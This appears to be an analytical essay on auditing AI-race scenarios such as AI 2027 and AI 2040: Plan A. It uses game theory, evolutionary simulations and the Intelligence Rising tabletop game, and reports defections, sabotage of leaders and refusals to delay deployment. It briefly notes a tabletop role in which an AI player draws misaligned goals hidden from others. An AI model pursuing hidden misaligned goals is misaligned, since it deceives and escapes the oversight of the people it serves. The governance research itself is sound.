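*Non-Cooperative Stability Definitions for Strategic Analysis of Generic Water Resources Conflicts* (Madani and Hipel, 2011) compares six definitions of stability that assume different degrees of foresight and caution. One of them, general metarationality, counts any reply as a deterrent if it would leave the first actor worse off than where it started, even if it also hurts whoever makes it. The choice of definition matters for the plan in *AI 2040: Plan A* to destroy data centres. Suppose one country starts a sprint to superintelligence and the other can either do nothing or destroy both countries' data centres. If destroying them is worse for the second country than doing nothing, as Tom Davidson of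 Forethought suspects, the deal passes general metarationality but fails sequential stability. If the second country fears the sprint more than economic ruin, the deal passes both. Whether the deal passes sequential stability therefore depends on which outcome the second country prefers, and the auditor can look for evidence of that preference without putting a number on either outcome.

Madani and Hipel suggest that an equilibrium is more likely to be the final result if it is stable under many definitions of stability. Mutual pause is stable under every definition they consider in which players look at least two moves ahead. But mutual racing is stable under all of these and under Nash's definition, so by their rule it is the more likely result. They also cite evidence that people often can't think more than a few moves ahead.

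Rankings can change as well. *Sustainable Conflict Resolution*, a University of Waterloo thesis, notes that rivals in a long conflict may keep an equilibrium for decades before it collapses, which a single-round model can't explain. The analyst therefore has to rank the states again whenever an actor's goals change.

### Sweeping the uncertain payoffs

When the analyst doesn't know the right payoffs, one answer is to try many of them and count how often the intended outcome survives. The covert-project game shows how. Keep winning at 100, a race at 30 and the project's cost at 2. Give the project an 8%, 15% or 25% chance of winning and a 20%, 40% or 60% chance of being caught. The break-even values for the nine combinations are:

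| | Caught 20% of the time | Caught 40% of the time | Caught 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wins 8% of the time** | 45 | 40 | 37 |
| **Wins 15% of the time** | 56 | 47 | 43 |
| **Wins 25% of the time** | 66 | 56 | 50 |

If the treaty could be worth 40, 50 or 60 to State A, there are 27 cases. The table's break-even values of 40 and 50 are 39.5 and 50.2 before rounding. State A complies in two of the nine cases when the treaty is worth 40, five when it is worth 50 and eight when it is worth 60. The intended outcome survives in 15 of the 27 cases, or 56%.

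A complies in three of nine cases when the chance of catching the project is 20%, and in six of nine when it is 40% or 60%. Reducing the project's chance of winning from 25% to 8% has a larger effect, raising compliance from two of nine cases to eight. Within these ranges, an author who wants the treaty to hold would do better to explain why a covert project would fail than to add more inspectors.

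The 56% depends on which values the analyst tried, so it is not the probability that the treaty survives. Adding a treaty value of 70, at which A always complies, would raise it to 67%. The analyst should therefore choose the ranges and the reasons for them before computing any results, and report both. The analyst should also exclude combinations of values that can't occur together. A large project, for example, may be both more likely to win and easier to find, so treating the two chances as unrelated would include many unrealistic cases.

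Changing one input at a time, as Gan does for most results, shows clearly what each input does but can miss their combined effects. In the covert-project game, a treaty worth 46 survives either weaker inspections or a project with a 15% chance of winning, but not both together, because V* is then 56.

The analyst can also vary the rankings of the outcomes. If pausing alone is always a state's worst result, there are six ways to order the other three (mutual pause, mutual race and racing alone). If both states share the same order, mutual pause is Nash stable in the three orders that put it above racing alone. It is sequentially stable in those three and in the prisoner's dilemma. It fails both tests only in the two orders that rank it last of the three. Both of those orders put a mutual race above a mutual pause, so a critic who accepts that the states prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race,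 and that each could respond in time if the other raced, has to attack the pause some other way.

### Chosen payoffs, missing moves and several equilibria

An author can make almost any outcome stable by choosing the payoffs to fit. In the starting case, State A cheats if it values the treaty at 36 and complies if it values it at 38, and no reader could say which value is right. The debate over whether an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma also depends on the choice of payoffs. *The Manhattan Trap* treats the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather pause if it could be sure that the other would too. The two sides can agree on the players and their moves and disagree only about whether racing alone is better than pausing together. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) calculates how much a state must stand to lose from racing before a pause is in its interest, so that readers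 can compare the thresholds with their own estimates. An author could also let a critic of the scenario assign the payoffs.

A game tests only the moves the analyst has listed. State A might rent computers in a country outside the treaty, or persuade B's allies to demand weaker inspections. If these moves aren't in the tree, the treaty can pass every check and still have a profitable deviation. Kato's version of the Graph Model lets the analyst mark an option as unknown or as having conflicting evidence, but the analyst still has to think of the option first. This marking would suit reports of a hidden stock of chips. Kato also points to related work on actors who are unaware of some of their own or their rivals' options. There too, the analyst has to know about an option to leave it out of an actor's view.

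A game may also have several equilibria, and checking for profitable deviations doesn't show which one will occur. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium in Gan's game even when the pause is one too. Repetition adds many more. Manea shows that patient players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma can sustain cooperation in two rounds out of every three, or take turns exploiting each other. With the pause-or-race payoffs, two states could take turns racing while the other pauses, with both racing permanently if either breaks the pattern. This needs a discount factor of only 0.25, compared with 0.5 for a permanent mutual pause. Few authors would write a scenario like this, but it passes the test as well as the treaty does.

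## Race models and agent-based simulations

An analyst can work out by hand what two states would do in a game with a few moves, but this is impractical for ten companies that watch one another, change policy when a rival does better and may have an accident at any time. In an agent-based simulation, the analyst writes rules for how each actor behaves, and a computer applies them. Because chance affects the result, the analyst runs the simulation thousands of times and counts how often each outcome occurs. The drawback is that the actors follow their rules even when another choice would serve them better.

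### Trading safety for speed

AI developers can often go faster by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short mathematical model of this trade-off, and later simulations of AI races start from the same trade-off.

The model has n teams. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s, in which case the team gets 1. Otherwise it causes a disaster and every team gets 0. If a rival's AI works, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards rivals. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, capability affects who wins much more than cutting corners on safety does.

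Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than seeing a rival win, so it gains εse/µ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

`s = µ / (en)`

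or at total safety if this comes to more than 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises.

How many precautions teams take also depends on what they know. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take fewer precautions. If every team knows every capability, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, because if the leader were any safer, the second team would gain by taking fewer precautions. A leader that is barely ahead therefore takes almost none. OpenBrain is in this position in *AI 2027* when its committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

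With µ at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody's capability** | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| **Only its own** | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| **Everyone's** | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Adding teams can also make the race slightly safer if each team knows only its own capability and µ is large. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With µ at 4 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and reaches the more usual conclusion that splitting the industry among more firms raises the risk. Beyond a critical number of firms,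 they race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowledge adds to the danger, but teams choose their safety level only once, so they can't respond to anything they learn later. The finding may therefore not apply to *AI 2040: Plan A*, which makes companies publish their research. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's AI is more capable than safety research can handle. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, the leader pauses until safety research catches up. At intermediate risk, racing and pausing are both equilibria, and faster safety research doesn't always remove the racing equilibrium.

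Fudenberg and Koh find that a pause is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest progress for a while, because a firm that breaks the pause can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Openness can therefore make a race more dangerous when a firm can respond only by cutting corners, and safer when it can respond to a rival's sprint by sprinting too. Plan A depends on the second effect, so an auditor needs to check that governments could act on what companies publish.

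### Players who copy success

The teams in these models calculate their best choice. In evolutionary game theory, players follow simple strategies and tend to copy others who earn more. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) used this approach to study an AI race in a population of 100 players who compete in pairs.

A safe player needs W rounds to finish the race. An unsafe player skips safety precautions and works s times as fast. In each round the two players share a market benefit b in proportion to their speeds, and a safe player pays a cost c. With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, two safe players get 1 each per round and two unsafe players get 2 each. When an unsafe player faces a safe one, the unsafe player gets 2.4 and the other gets 0.6. Whoever finishes first also wins a large prize, B, which the players split if they tie. An unsafe player loses everything with probability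 p_r, the risk of a setback.

Suppose the prize is 10,000, the race takes 100 rounds and the risk of a setback is 60%. The average payoffs per round, including the prize, are then:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe player** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe player** | 61 | 31 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Players don't work that out, however. Each compares its payoff, f_own, with another player's, f_other, and copies that player's strategy with probability

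`1 / (1 + exp(−β(f_other − f_own)))`

where β is the strength of imitation. If the other player earns 50 more, the chance of copying is 62% when β is 0.01 and 99% when β is 0.1. Now and then a player tries a strategy at random. The researchers then calculate how much of the time the population spends in each strategy.

With these speeds and a short race, safe conduct takes hold only if the risk of a setback is above 78%. The general threshold is 1 − 1/(3s), because a player who meets one safe rival and one unsafe rival wins half a prize by being safe, but wins three times as much, s times as fast, by being unsafe. Between 33% and 78%, which Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone, unsafe conduct spreads although everyone would do better if all were safe. Below 33%, or 1 − 1/s in general, unsafe conduct spreads and also earns the group more, so they call this the innovation zone and warn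 against regulating it.

The innovation zone depends on measuring payoffs per round, which rewards finishing early. If players cared about their total from a single race, two unsafe players would split the same prize as two safe ones but also risk losing it. The innovation zone would almost vanish, and the dilemma zone would run from just above 0% to about 66%. The total seems the better measure for a race to superintelligence, which happens once.

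As the number of teams in a race rises above two, the dilemma zone grows until safe conduct no longer prevails at any level of risk, because a single unsafe team can take the prize from all the safe ones. Starting safe and then copying the rival's last move doesn't help in a short race. Safe strategies do better when the race is so long that the prize adds little to each round's earnings, provided that unsafe players face enough risk of a setback or of getting caught. In scenarios that end in a sudden, decisive victory, by contrast, the prize makes up most of the winner's earnings.

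### Sanctions

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds safe players who punish unsafe ones, for instance by reporting them or refusing to work with them. Punishment slows both players. If it is severe enough to stop both, punishers tend to replace unsafe players throughout the dilemma zone, while milder punishment works in only part of it. In the innovation zone, punishment that slows the punisher little and the unsafe player a lot suppresses risk-taking that would have benefited the group. Rewarding safe players avoids this problem but usually does less to reduce unsafe conduct in the dilemma zone.

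Another possibility is to punish unsafe conduct only when players have voluntarily committed to safety, as in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021). According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), this greatly reduces unsafe conduct in the dilemma zone without over-regulating the innovation zone.

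Even successful punishers may not last. When everyone is safe, players who never punish earn as much as punishers and can replace them by chance. Unsafe players then spread until punishers return, and the cycle starts again. A treaty could decay in the same way if years without a violation led governments to neglect inspections.

### Regulators, users and firms that learn

Several recent models give regulators and users their own strategies. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) models populations of regulators, AI companies and users, in which a strategy spreads when it earns more than its population's average. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) also includes journalists and other commentators who can investigate developers or regulators. It builds on an earlier finding that safe development depended on users trusting developers only when regulators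 were effective. Public trust can therefore help sustain an agreement in a scenario, so the audit may need a separate entry for the public.

*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates firms that learn from experience how close they can go to a legal limit. The simulation bears on the worry that companies would gradually bend Plan A's publication rules, although its firms are invented and are not AI laboratories. The measure of conduct close to the limit was 0.367 under ambiguous rules and 0.411 under precise rules that a computer could check, perhaps because precise rules make the limit easier to find. Ordinary rule updates slightly reduced harm to consumers, from 0.202 to 0.194, but did not reliably stop firms from testing the limit. Measures aimed specifically at gaming reduced conduct near the limit by 0.032 without a larger budget. Making Plan A's rules more precise to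 prevent gradual bending may therefore make the problem worse.

### Adding deviators to the intended outcome

To test a scenario with such a model, the analyst starts every player in the intended outcome, such as a treaty they all keep, and then switches one or a few players to a deviation that an audit has identified. The analyst runs the model many times to see whether the deviation spreads or dies out and where the population ends up, which an audit does not show.

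Han and colleagues give a formula for the chance that a single deviator's strategy takes over. If safe and unsafe players always earned the same, the strategy of one unsafe player among 99 safe ones would take over 1% of the time by luck. With the payoffs in the table above and β at 0.01, the formula gives 11%, so the safe outcome is unstable. If the risk of a setback is 90% instead of 60%, the chance falls below one in ten million.

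The analyst should also try larger groups of deviators. At a 90% risk, unsafe players earn less than safe ones until there are 83 of them. After that, they earn more, and the remaining safe players have a reason to join them. Players who comply but never punish are also worth adding, since they can weaken a treaty without breaking it.

### Rules of behaviour in place of interests

These results depend on how strongly players imitate success. At a 60% risk, raising the strength of imitation, β, from 0.01 to 0.1 raises the deviator's chance of taking over from 11% to 65%, although nobody's interests have changed. Imitation also requires earlier races to learn from. If the first country to build superintelligence wins for good, there is no next race in which the others could copy a successful cheater. They have to look ahead, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do.

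An experiment suggests that people imitate success only weakly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a similar race online. With strong imitation, the evolutionary model predicts that most players will open with an unsafe move when the maximum risk of a setback is 60% and a safe one when it is 90%. People chose unsafe development about equally often at both levels, and the model fitted their behaviour best with weak imitation (β = 0.01) and frequent random changes of strategy. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) later gave the same race to language models.

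People were more likely to make unsafe choices after their rival had made one, and also tended to make them when they had fallen behind. The researchers found these patterns in exploratory analyses after their preregistered hypotheses failed, so the patterns need a new test. If they hold for governments, a simulated state that responds to its position in the race would be more realistic than one that copies whoever earns most.

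### Payoffs without data and populations without names

Han and colleagues turned to a model partly because data on the AI race are hard to get, so no measurement supports a prize of 10,000 or a market benefit of 4. The payoff structure is also disputable. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, finds that existing models largely assume the winner takes everything, whereas the winner in AI development often takes most of the prize rather than all of it. Under Plan A, the countries share the benefits, so its author could fairly reject a test in which the first to finish takes the whole prize.

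The number of players can matter as much as the payoffs. Most AI scenarios depend on about five actors, and luck plays a much larger part among five players than among 100. With β at 0.01, the formula gives these chances that one unsafe player's strategy takes over:

| | 100 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|
| **Both strategies earn the same** | 1% | 20% |
| **60% risk of a setback** | 11% | 32% |
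| **90% risk of a setback** | Less than 0.00001% | 15% |

When the risk is 90%, a single deviator seems unable to overturn the safe outcome among 100 players, but among five it does so about one time in seven. The players in this model are also interchangeable. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent has nearly all of China's computing power, so if it deviates, the other actors can't outnumber it the way 99 safe players outnumber one unsafe player. A simulation of that scenario would have to give each actor its own resources, goals and options.

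## Intelligence Rising and what 43 games showed

Unlike simulated players, which can do only what their rules allow, people at a table can invent moves that the designers never considered. Avin and colleagues' role-play game, now called Intelligence Rising, has let people do this in an imagined AI race since 2017. The game starts near the present and has no intended outcome, so it doesn't test a particular scenario, but it can show an auditor which deviations players keep choosing. It's hard to tell whether those choices come from the actors' incentives or from the game's rules.

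### From free play to fixed rules

The first version was a role-play in July 2017 involving Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). According to CSER's project page, *Intelligence Rising*, the role-play "did not end well". Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher developed the free-form game over the next two years. They tried including teams that neither developed advanced AI nor governed the companies that did, but found that these teams had few moves and rarely affected the result.

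In September 2019 they and several colleagues spent five days turning the exercise into a structured game for two governments and two technology companies. During the pandemic they built an online version, which added formal conditions for winning and losing. In-person games resumed in 2022, using the online materials.

Having only four teams makes the game manageable but hides some deviations. Canada and Mongolia, which host the data centres in *AI 2040: Plan A*, would have no players, so they could refuse only if the facilitator thought of it.

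### One turn

A turn takes about half an hour and represents two years. The teams negotiate, and then each chooses two policy actions. These can be almost anything, such as a subsidy, a treaty or a blockade. A government that uses one on winning an election has only one left for everything else. Each team also divides its AI researchers among projects.

Each team has scores for hard power (military force), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget. Teams use these to carry out actions, and successful actions can raise the scores. For example, a team that develops automated propaganda gains a point of soft power.

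*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of slides for players, requires at least one of the two actions to be public. The other can be secret, and so can research. Teams commit to their moves before learning what the others chose, and the facilitator then resolves all the moves together. The facilitator rolls six-sided dice for an action, and each 5 or 6 counts as a success. If one success is enough, a single die gives a 33% chance and three dice give 70%.

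If a government secretly hacks its treaty partner, the partner can't respond until the next turn, two years later in the story, because it has already committed its own moves.

Research in the game advances along two tracks, one for language and models of the world and the other for systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Basic research opens up new products and capabilities, and eventually the next level. At the fourth and last level, a team can build either AGI, which in this game means a single system that pursues goals, or "comprehensive AI services", a collection of more specialised systems. The designers call both radically transformative AI, meaning AI that would change life as much as farming or the steam engine did. Some products raise "concerns", such as disinformation, which lower a shared score for global stability unless somebody deals with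 them.

A team wins if one of its powers stays three points above the next highest for a full turn. It also wins by safely developing either form of the most advanced AI. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero or if any team builds the most advanced AI without sufficient safety measures. The facilitator usually rolls dice to decide whether a system is safe, and earlier safety research improves the odds.

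After teams sign an agreement on AI, the facilitator can add a defection check. Each party secretly tells the facilitator whether it will comply or try to cheat. The more effort the parties have put into verification, the harder it is to cheat.

### How the games became a study

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. The 2024 preprint gives more detail on some points. Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher ran all the games and wrote the study with Alexander Saeri, who had not facilitated any. They had also designed the game and found most groups by word of mouth, both of which may have biased the results.

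A game usually had 8 to 12 players, in teams of two or three. Students, think tanks and insurance companies took part, and four games were for AI companies. In at least 39 games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

Facilitators were supposed to fill in a form after each game, recounting the main events and rating how prominent eleven themes had been, such as espionage and military threats. They did so for only 17 of the 43 games. They also wrote a report for the client for about a quarter of the games. Saeri gave each facilitator a summary of their own forms. Each facilitator then separately listed recurring storylines and strategies, and the three sorted their lists into 12 groups in a session that Saeri led.

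The findings are therefore mostly what three people remembered, described with words like "often" and "in quite a few games" instead of counts. The study doesn't report how many treaties players signed or how many failed. It is good evidence that players kept making certain moves, but it can't show how often they made them. The core rules also hardly changed during these four years, which makes the games easier to compare but means that nobody checked whether the findings would hold under different rules.

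### Few agreements and frequent defections

Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. In those games, usually at least one party with substantial resources for AI research defected. More often, the two blocs raced until the last turns and then negotiated in a hurry, usually without finding terms that satisfied both governments. Some of the agreements they did reach ended in cyberattacks or military conflict in the game's closing minutes.

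The defection check may itself produce some of these defections, because it gives every party a private chance to cheat when some might not have thought of it. Having several parties also makes it more likely that at least one will defect. If the two governments and two companies all joined a treaty and each independently complied 80% of the time, all four would comply in 0.8⁴, or 41%, of treaties. The other 59% would have at least one defector, even though each party usually keeps its word.

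The last turn also removes the main reason to comply in a repeated game, because the other teams can't punish cheating afterward. Real governments have no scheduled last turn, but they may behave as if they had one if they believe that the first superintelligence will settle everything. Last-turn cheating therefore can't be dismissed as an effect of the game's format.

In the preprint, Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that deciding to pause before reaching the most advanced AI often prevented a catastrophe, though they suspect that such caution is less realistic. The best results came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several years and then signed agreements with strict verification. In the first structured games, Avin and colleagues had also found that cooperation was easier to establish early and that some coalitions were stable.

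This pattern casts more doubt on the late deal in the 2026 sequel to *AI 2027* than on the early one in *AI 2040: Plan A*. *Plan A* still has to explain why governments would act early, since players seldom did.

### How one agreement collapsed

The facilitator and players of one online game later published accounts of a treaty that failed. The American team spent three turns persuading China, Alphabet and Tencent to stop most research that would make AI more capable. Under the treaty, each government would police its own company, and safety research would be public. But the facilitator controlled the other AI companies, which hadn't signed and continued their research.

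China's player had played before and had been secretly building up cyber power since the first turn. When China came close to winning this way, the American team agreed to ignore Alphabet's research into cyberweapons, which broke the treaty. Alphabet then started working on AGI too. Its player reasoned that a company outside the treaty might build it first, and that Alphabet had done the most safety research. He had wanted to do this in secret but didn't understand how secret moves worked.

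In one game, China attacked Alphabet's headquarters with conventional forces and hacked its servers. That left Alphabet with a single die to roll for AGI, and the roll failed. The United States retaliated with nuclear weapons, but China's cyber network was too widely distributed to destroy, and China won.

Given what the players wanted, each defection was a reasonable response to the one before. The defections happened partly because the treaty didn't cover every capable company and nobody had arranged to check on the signatories, and both gaps would also worry an auditor of a real treaty. Another cause was a rule that China could win by being three points ahead in cyber power. The Americans first broke the treaty to prevent this, but nothing in the real world corresponds to that exact threshold. One American player later regretted the decision because he realised that another team's victory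 would have been better than everyone losing. He asked for a version of the game that all the teams could win together.

Inexperience and haste also mattered. China's player left a ban on hacking out of the final text of an agreement, and the American player, who had to sign before the turn ended, didn't notice. Government lawyers would probably have caught the omission.

### Attacks on the leader

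In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked to stop the leader from completing the most advanced AI. The attacker was usually a government working with a company, and it often used a cyberattack. Some attacks were military, and a few games included nuclear strikes. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that military conflict never improved the outcome. It destroyed data centres and safety research, and gave the survivors a reason to rush their systems into use.

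The winning conditions encourage such attacks. Suppose that a runner-up values its own victory at 1, a collective loss at 0 and a rival's victory at v. If it does nothing, the leader has a 60% chance of winning, and otherwise everyone loses. If it attacks, it has a 10% chance of winning itself and the leader's chance falls to 30%. Attacking is the better choice when

`0.1 + 0.3v > 0.6v`

which is true when v is below one third. The player slides list who wins and when everyone loses, but don't specify how much better a rival's victory is than a collective loss. A competitive player who counts both simply as losing has a v of zero and should attack, even though this raises the chance of a collective loss from 40% to 60%. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, this player has the maximum enmity towards rivals.

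Leaders might set v low for reasons unrelated to points. The facilitators think runners-up felt justified in attacking because no treaty protected their country's independence if the other side won. Hendrycks and colleagues, without relying on a game, also expect a state that is losing the race to sabotage the leader. The attacks fit their theory, but they would also happen if the players only wanted to win. Facilitators could help separate the two explanations by telling players that losing the race but keeping their country's independence is worth, say, half as much as winning.

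The facilitators came to see that when one side's AI would dominate, guaranteeing the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments was critical to a good ending. Such a guarantee raises v, which reduces the motive to attack. But the facilitators could not see what would stop the winner from breaking its promise once it had the AI, unless each side could check that the other had built the guarantee into its systems.

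In around a third of the most recent games, China also invaded Taiwan and seized the factories of TSMC, the main manufacturer of advanced AI chips, because it wanted computing power. This set American companies back significantly, although disruptions to the chip supply generally slowed AI progress without stopping it. In *AI 2027*, Chinese officials only debate acting against Taiwan. The games suggest that the scenario should explain why they decide against it.

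### Reaching the most advanced AI together

More than one team often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn. Each then made its own safety roll, and the ending was bad if any system was unsafe. If each system had a 70% chance of being safe, the chance that all of them were safe would be 49% with two teams and 34% with three.

At least three rules make a tie more likely. When one team publishes a breakthrough, the others can build on it, and the facilitator sometimes announces that someone outside the game has made the same discovery. Teams can also steal research just before the end. Because a turn represents two years, two teams can tie even if one would have finished many months before the other. The game couldn't represent OpenBrain's two-month lead in *AI 2027*, so its ties aren't evidence against a scenario in which a short lead decides the outcome. Shorter turns near the end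 would help the game represent such leads.

### No team delayed deployment

In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy the most advanced AI whether it wanted to wait. No team chose to delay because of imminent safety concerns, though many of these players knew about the risks. Those playing companies had often spent earlier turns telling governments how important safety was, but they tended to neglect safety research until the end or try to get governments to pay for it.

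This supports the race ending of *AI 2027* more than the slowdown ending. But waiting is unattractive under the game's rules, because a rival that deploys safely while others wait wins. A delay of a full turn also takes two years, far longer than OpenBrain's lead. Players have also been at the table for about four hours by then, and rolling the dice will end the game.

Teams seem to refuse delays more because of competition than because of carelessness. In the online game with the failed treaty, China had no serious rival left when it spent years checking its system before deploying it fully. The pauses that often went well took place before any team had a finished system, and usually needed the other teams to cooperate. A facilitator could test this explanation by offering the leading team a three-month delay that no rival could use to catch up. If teams still refused, competition would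 not be the reason.

### National blocs

Teams nearly always sided with their own country. Players representing China and its technology company often sat at the same table and planned their moves together without being told to. American companies usually worked with the US government too, but they wanted something in return, such as favourable regulation. They also acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did.

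The choice of teams makes these blocs likely, because each country has one government and one company, and the obvious partner for each company is its own government. The rules for nationalisation also treat the two countries differently. When an American team tries to take over a company, the facilitator requires extra dice rolls to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. Chinese takeovers are easier, and players on the Chinese side use them more. The facilitators consider this difference realistic, but the games can't confirm it because the rules assume it.

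American teams very rarely used the Defense Production Act, which the president uses in *AI 2027*. The facilitators think that companies avoided this because they had gained so much money and influence by the later turns. More often, the government and a company formed a partnership, and the company kept the final decision on deployment. This lends some support to critics who doubt that Google or xAI would give up its computing power for so little in return, although the extra rolls may also have discouraged American players from trying.

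### Findings that lie close to the rules

Several other findings bear on whether agreements would last, and each has a rule that might account for it.

| What players did | Rule that might have produced it | Change that would test this |
|---|---|---|
| Companies almost always raced when all research was public | A published breakthrough helps every team reach the next level | Let regulators forbid the use of published methods |
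| Governments reacted late, and global stability fell, for example from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn | Each product can raise new concerns, and governments have only two actions | Give governments more actions |
| Changes of president disrupted American agreements | Dice help decide an American election every two turns | Add a struggle over the leadership in China |
| Teams stole AI models and research secrets | Teams have a score for cyber power and can use it secretly | Make failed thefts public |

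The first finding is relevant to the publication rule in *AI 2040: Plan A*, but companies in the game can use whatever they learn, so the games show what might happen if Plan A kept that rule and its regulators failed.

The designers built the second finding into the game. They wanted companies to race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early, so the only new result is that governments seldom did. They also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, to surprise the players, and later found that the game's pace was closer to what happened than their own forecasts were.

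A change from a Democratic to a Republican president was usually very disruptive to trust and existing agreements, but the extent depended on how players portrayed the new president. The facilitators noticed that even American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to one of the other. The games are therefore weak evidence about what a particular president would do. China looked steadier and more careful about safety in the games, but most players came from Europe and North America, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese roles.

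### Later versions

In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" that draws on recent research into how governments could regulate the most advanced AI. The study leaves out all the games that used it. Players on government teams had struggled to think of effective regulations, so the tree's worked-out policies might lead them to act earlier. Comparing the games that used the tree with the 43 in the study would show whether government teams reacted late because of governments' incentives or because players lacked ideas.

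The list of companies has changed too. The preprint acknowledges that the game focused on large firms such as Alphabet and Microsoft while start-ups were producing many of the best systems. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), by March 2025 players typically represented companies like OpenAI or DeepSeek, and a larger group could add Google or another firm. A full game took four to five hours and an abbreviated one about three. Gruetzemacher told Axios that attempts to shorten it further had failed. He also said that the race was very sensitive to changes of power in the United States, and that safety sometimes remained a priority when governments treated it as part of national security.

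CSER lists five versions of the game, including a board game for teaching and free-form role-plays for large groups and senior decision-makers. Some of these could test the findings under different rules. For example, if a runner-up attacked the leader in a free-form game without points or winning conditions, it would not be doing so to win the game.

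## Replaying published forecasts at the table

Intelligence Rising begins near the present, so its players never face the exact choices in a published forecast. An organiser can present those choices by stopping a forecast at a chosen date, assigning its actors' roles to players, and letting them choose their own actions from there. If the players depart from the forecast, the organiser can ask who departed first and what that player hoped to gain.

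A game can only test choices made after its start date. The AI Futures Project's game starts in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms the best human programmers and China has stolen its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Players can therefore test whether Washington would slow down that autumn, but not Gatlen's suggestion that China would have done better to save its spies for a later system.

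According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, April 2027 is the last point in the story that feels anything like a robust prediction. The project thinks that governments probably won't intervene in a major way before a company automates research engineering, and that no company's security is likely to stop China soon. After April 2027, it expects major governments to consider extreme moves.

The game still follows the technical forecast after the script ends. Steven Adler, an AI researcher who wrote about playing the game in 2025, explains that AI abilities advance at the pace *AI 2027* predicts while the players choose everything else. A critic who thinks that pace is too fast will learn little from the result.

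### How the project's game works

The exercise lasts four hours and needs 8 to 14 people. Past players include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an announcement by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes a later version that starts in January 2028. Its roles are the US government, the leadership and the safety team of a leading AI company, China, the press and public, and the AIs themselves. Other games have had a player for Europe. Each player does what their actor would realistically do, given what it knows and wants. The facilitator, whom the Montréal organisers call "Reality", plays the rest of the world and rules on contested actions, rolling dice when the result is uncertain.

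A turn lasts about 30 minutes and covers one to three months, so a game has room for at most eight turns, which cover between eight months and two years of the story. One-month turns can represent OpenBrain's two-month lead, because the leader stays two turns ahead. Three-month turns are too long to show that lead, as are the two-year turns in Intelligence Rising. In *AI Endgame Simulation Game (ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise)*, Parzival announced a volunteer rerun in Munich with ten-minute turns of one month each. These turns keep a short lead visible but give players a third of the usual time to negotiate before they act.

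The person playing the AI draws its goals at random from a distribution that includes aligned goals, misaligned goals and mixtures of the two. The other players may not know which goals were drawn. This resembles the advice to audit a scenario once for each goal its AI might have, except that each game tests only the goals drawn for it. If one kind of goal has a 20% chance of being drawn, the chance that it never comes up is 33% over five games and less than 1% over 25.

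### What the games contributed to AI 2027

*AI 2027* drew on approximately 25 tabletop exercises and on feedback from more than 100 people. The project's *About Us* page mentions "more than a dozen" exercises with hundreds of different people, which is compatible with 25. The higher figure fits the number of people better, since 25 games of 8 to 14 players have 200 to 350 places. The project had run more than 30 games in all by the time it wrote the *About Us* page.

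The authors describe the games' effect on their text only in general terms. They say running the games forced them to be much more concrete than such discussions usually are, and gave them a better sense of the strategic landscape. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They don't connect any passage to a particular game, so readers can't tell whether players changed the plot or mostly confirmed what the authors already expected. The influence is easier to see in the 2026 sequel, because Kokotajlo cited the games to support its sudden treaty.

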